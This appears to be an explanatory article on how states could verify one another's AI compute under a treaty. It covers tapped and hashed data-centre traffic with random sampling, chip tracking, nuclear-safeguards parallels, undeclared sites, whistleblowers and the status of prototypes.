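Customs, banking and whistleblower methods have a long history in other fields. Wasil and colleagues judge that the two methods built into chips still need research and that there has been little work on linking energy readings to AI training.

Chip-factory inspections look promising for generalists because few companies can make advanced chips, and the latest chips require lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML. An engineer could calculate how many chips one machine can help produce in a year. An inspector could then count the machines and work out the factory's maximum annual output.

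States could evade most of these methods. They could put a data centre inside a power station to disguise its electricity use, pump its heat into a lake, or move AI development to an organisation not registered as a developer. A generalist comparing records would probably notice a move to an unregistered organisation only if money or staff moved too.

### Taps, hashes and random samples

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes how two states could check each other's declared data centres. It is a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The design assumes that the inspected state and its companies work together to hide violations, and that the verifier would steal their models if it could. The paper is an early draft, and Cankaya invites experts to find mistakes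 in it.

A network tap is a device that copies the traffic on a cable, usually without interrupting it. The taps in this system also calculate hashes, which are short strings of characters computed from data. Changing one letter of the data changes the hash completely, and nobody can feasibly work out the data from the hash. A hash can therefore serve as a cryptographic commitment. If a state gives the verifier a hash in March, it cannot substitute different data in June without the verifier noticing.

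The system works as follows:

1. Guards, cameras and sensors ensure that the servers can communicate with the outside only through cables that have taps.
2. Each tap copies the passing traffic and calculates a hash for every group of data packets. It does not know whether the packets contain a user's question or a software update.
3. The tap sends the hashes to both states. The inspected state recalculates them from its own copy of the traffic to make sure that the tap is not leaking anything else.
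4. The inspected state keeps the original data, or a way to reproduce it, and writes a manifest that says what each range of hashes represents.
5. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The inspected state must supply the matching data to a secure auditing facility, which is inside its own data centre and cut off from other networks.
6. Computers in the facility check the data against the hashes, re-run the declared work and look for forbidden uses.
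7. At least three separate sets of computers do this, one trusted by each state and one by a third party. A result leaves the facility only if they agree.

If everything is in order, the verifier may learn only which hashes passed. The prompts, answers and model weights never leave the data centre.

Neither state has to trust the other's chips, but both have to trust some simple optical parts, such as splitters that send the same light down two fibres and devices that let light travel in only one direction. These parts contain no circuits that could run hidden software, and an inspector could examine them under a microscope or send one to a laboratory.

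By the sampling formula used for laboratory tests, the verifier would need only about 598 random checks for a 95% chance of finding banned work that made up 0.5% of the records, provided that every check recognised a violation. However, the sample reflects traffic rather than computation. A training run keeps much of its data inside the cluster, so it could use 0.5% of the chips and produce far less than 0.5% of the traffic at the taps. For training, Cankaya suggests enclosing the whole cluster or tapping its much faster internal network. The verifier could also compare the declared work with the amount the state's hardware could have done.

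Cankaya argues that the system need not catch every violation to deter a state that wants to stay undetected. Cheating does not pay if

chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain.

If the penalty for being caught is ten times what a state hopes to gain by cheating, any detection chance above 10% should be enough to deter it. But the other states must be willing to impose that penalty, and a government may underestimate its chances of being caught.

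A state could also try to smuggle data past the taps, for instance through radio signals or small changes in power use. Cankaya considers it more realistic to hold such channels below a few kilobits per second than to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, sending out a 100-gigabyte model would take about 25 years, but a page of text would take 16 seconds. The limit would therefore be much better at preventing a state from moving a model than from secretly using one. Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to detect is using an approved model for a banned purpose.

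### Who could carry out each step

A trained generalist could do more of this than the technology suggests.

| Step | Trained generalist | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Securing the site | Control doors, log visitors, watch cameras | Look for radio and power-line leaks |
| Installing taps | Compare cables with an approved drawing, apply seals | Design, test and examine the taps |
| Receiving hashes | Notice missing periods | Maintain the link |
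| Choosing samples | Draw them at random | None |
| Checking samples | Read the result | Build the facility and write the tests |
| Following up a mismatch | Run the agreed procedure, keep a record | Find the cause |

Each state can use its own engineers to build its computers and inspect the other side's equipment, so the states do not both have to trust every engineer. But the two sides have to agree on the design, the tests and the cause of any mismatch, which could be harder than finding a neutral expert.

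A generalist could act without help if the state cannot produce the data or the data does not match the hash, because either one is a failed check. A difference between the declared output and the re-run is harder to interpret, because AI chips round their results, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. To reproduce an output exactly, the engineers need to know the chip model, the software versions and how many requests the chip processed together. An honest operator who recorded one of these wrongly could appear to have cheated.

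If the three sets of computers disagree, no result leaves the facility, and someone has to find out why. Cankaya does not specify how investigations should work. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for clarification and, if doubts remain, moving to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown of the cluster. A diplomat could manage that process but would depend on engineers to judge whether an explanation was plausible.

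### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) rely on counts, instrument readings, laboratory samples and numbered seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, provided for 18 inspections a year, in which inspectors counted the warheads on a missile, among other tasks.

| Nuclear practice | Equivalent for AI chips | How well it carries over |
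|---|---|---|
| Counting items | Count servers and read serial numbers | Well at declared sites |
| Numbered seals | Seal server cabinets | Partly, since technicians must open them for repairs |
| Surveillance cameras | Film the server rooms | Well for movement, poorly for use |
| Checking a building's design during construction | Look for hidden rooms | Well |
| Portable radiation detectors | No close equivalent | Poorly |
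| Laboratory analysis | Re-run sampled work | Partly, and only with a reliable record |

The comparison works best for hardware. Chips, like containers of uranium, are physical objects that come from a small number of specialised factories. An inspector can number each one and notice if it goes missing.

Inspection with seals works much less well for verifying what chips do. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a first bomb. If an inspector seals that much in a store and finds the seal intact three months later, the plutonium has not been used. A chip can be used to serve customers one day and train a banned model the next, and look exactly the same afterwards. Unlike plutonium, the finished model can also be copied onto a drive that fits in a pocket.

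Inspecting warheads is a closer parallel to verifying AI than inspecting civilian nuclear fuel is, because the owner has to prove something about an object without revealing its design. Cankaya describes two American systems, CIVET and TRIS, that analyse a warhead's radiation behind an "information barrier". CIVET shows inspectors only whether the item passed. An AI auditing facility would likewise keep the secrets inside and release a short verdict.

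According to Cankaya, researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and have failed with anything more complex than very simple chips. An auditing facility has to re-run large AI models, which is far more complicated than analysing a radiation spectrum. Cankaya proposes comparing results from separate computers, each trusted by one side. This would avoid the need for a single machine that both sides trust, but nobody has yet shown that it works between two hostile states.

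### Data centres that nobody declared

The most serious objection to the system is that it cannot detect activity in a building without a tap. A state could declare 20 data centres, let inspectors connect taps at all of them and train a banned model at an undeclared 21st. The hashes and reports from the declared sites would still be accurate.

The hidden site might not have to be large. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. Satellite images and local power readings would then reveal much less.

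Baker and colleagues' main technical reply is to track the chips. A verifier would check randomly chosen chips, as in the CNAS proposal for exported chips, but would track chips from the factory until their destruction. If a state had moved 5,000 of a million listed chips to a secret site, the same 598 checks would probably select at least one of them. A generalist could do most of this work by asking to see each selected chip and reading its number, or by using the signed replies and timing checks that some chips may support.

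Tracking works only for chips on the list. States may already own many chips whose history nobody recorded, although a verifier could try to trace some of them. A state with its own chip industry could also keep part of its output off the list, so inspectors would have to check the factories too, and someone would have to find any undeclared ones.

Intelligence agencies can look for such places without permission. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. But an agency may refuse to reveal its source, and smaller treaty members then have to take its word. Its claims can be wrong, as the American claims about Iraqi weapons were in 2003.

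Whistleblowers can report details that no satellite could see. A data centre needs builders, electricians and suppliers as well as AI researchers, so far more people may know about it than appear on a model's list of contributors. Baker and colleagues give the example of a data centre hidden under water. Few companies have built underwater data centres, and a state that hired one of them would reveal the secret to the company's staff.

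Wasil and colleagues point to American securities law, under which three people received $83 million for exposing misconduct at Merrill Lynch. Such rewards may be less persuasive to someone who could go to prison for treason. Regular private meetings with inspectors would make it easier to report a violation, but inspectors can arrange them only with people they know about. That excludes the staff of a secret site, so the programme would depend on people at declared companies who had noticed missing chips or unexplained transfers of colleagues.

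Chip tracking, intelligence and whistleblowers are more convincing together than separately. If each had an independent 40% chance of exposing a hidden site, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. The 40% is invented, and the three chances are probably not independent, because a state that is good at keeping secrets would probably lower all of them at once.

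### What exists so far

Many of the parts exist in some form, but often for a different purpose or at a small scale. The table is based mainly on Cankaya's account.

| Component | Status |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network taps | In commercial use, for instance at the Frankfurt stock exchange |
| Fast hashing in simple circuits | Research designs, but no known product |
| Filter that removes hidden signals from network traffic | Prototype on a programmable switch at Rice University; no version in fixed circuits |
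| Exact re-running of AI work | Proof of concept with a small model, Qwen3 4B |
| Filling a server's memory to prove that it holds nothing else | Early experiments |
| AI "inspector" that judges what a server is doing | Demonstration using power, temperature and similar readings |
| Auditing facility with computers from three parties | Apparently unbuilt, though simpler systems have used some of the same ideas |
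| Whole system | On paper |

Cankaya offers a possible replacement for the auditing facility, the zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method that could let a state prove it ran a computation correctly without revealing the private data. Researchers have used it on a model with 13 billion parameters. One proof, covering 2,048 tokens, took 803 seconds on an A100, for work that normally takes less than a second. At that speed, 598 proofs a day would need six chips, which is affordable, but the largest current models would need many more. The proofs also use whole numbers, so they do not yet exactly reproduce the rounding of real AI chips.

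None of the prototypes shows how the complete system would perform against a state trying to defeat it. Baker and colleagues found that, in early 2025, little or no work was being done on most of the technical problems they listed. They recommend running pilot projects, then having expert teams attack the system, before any large-scale manufacture.

Cankaya wants a system that states could install within weeks or months for less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, of the cost of the monitored hardware. For a million chips at $50,000 each, 1% would be $500 million. Cankaya considers the traffic filter in fixed circuits the most ready to start building of the parts still missing.
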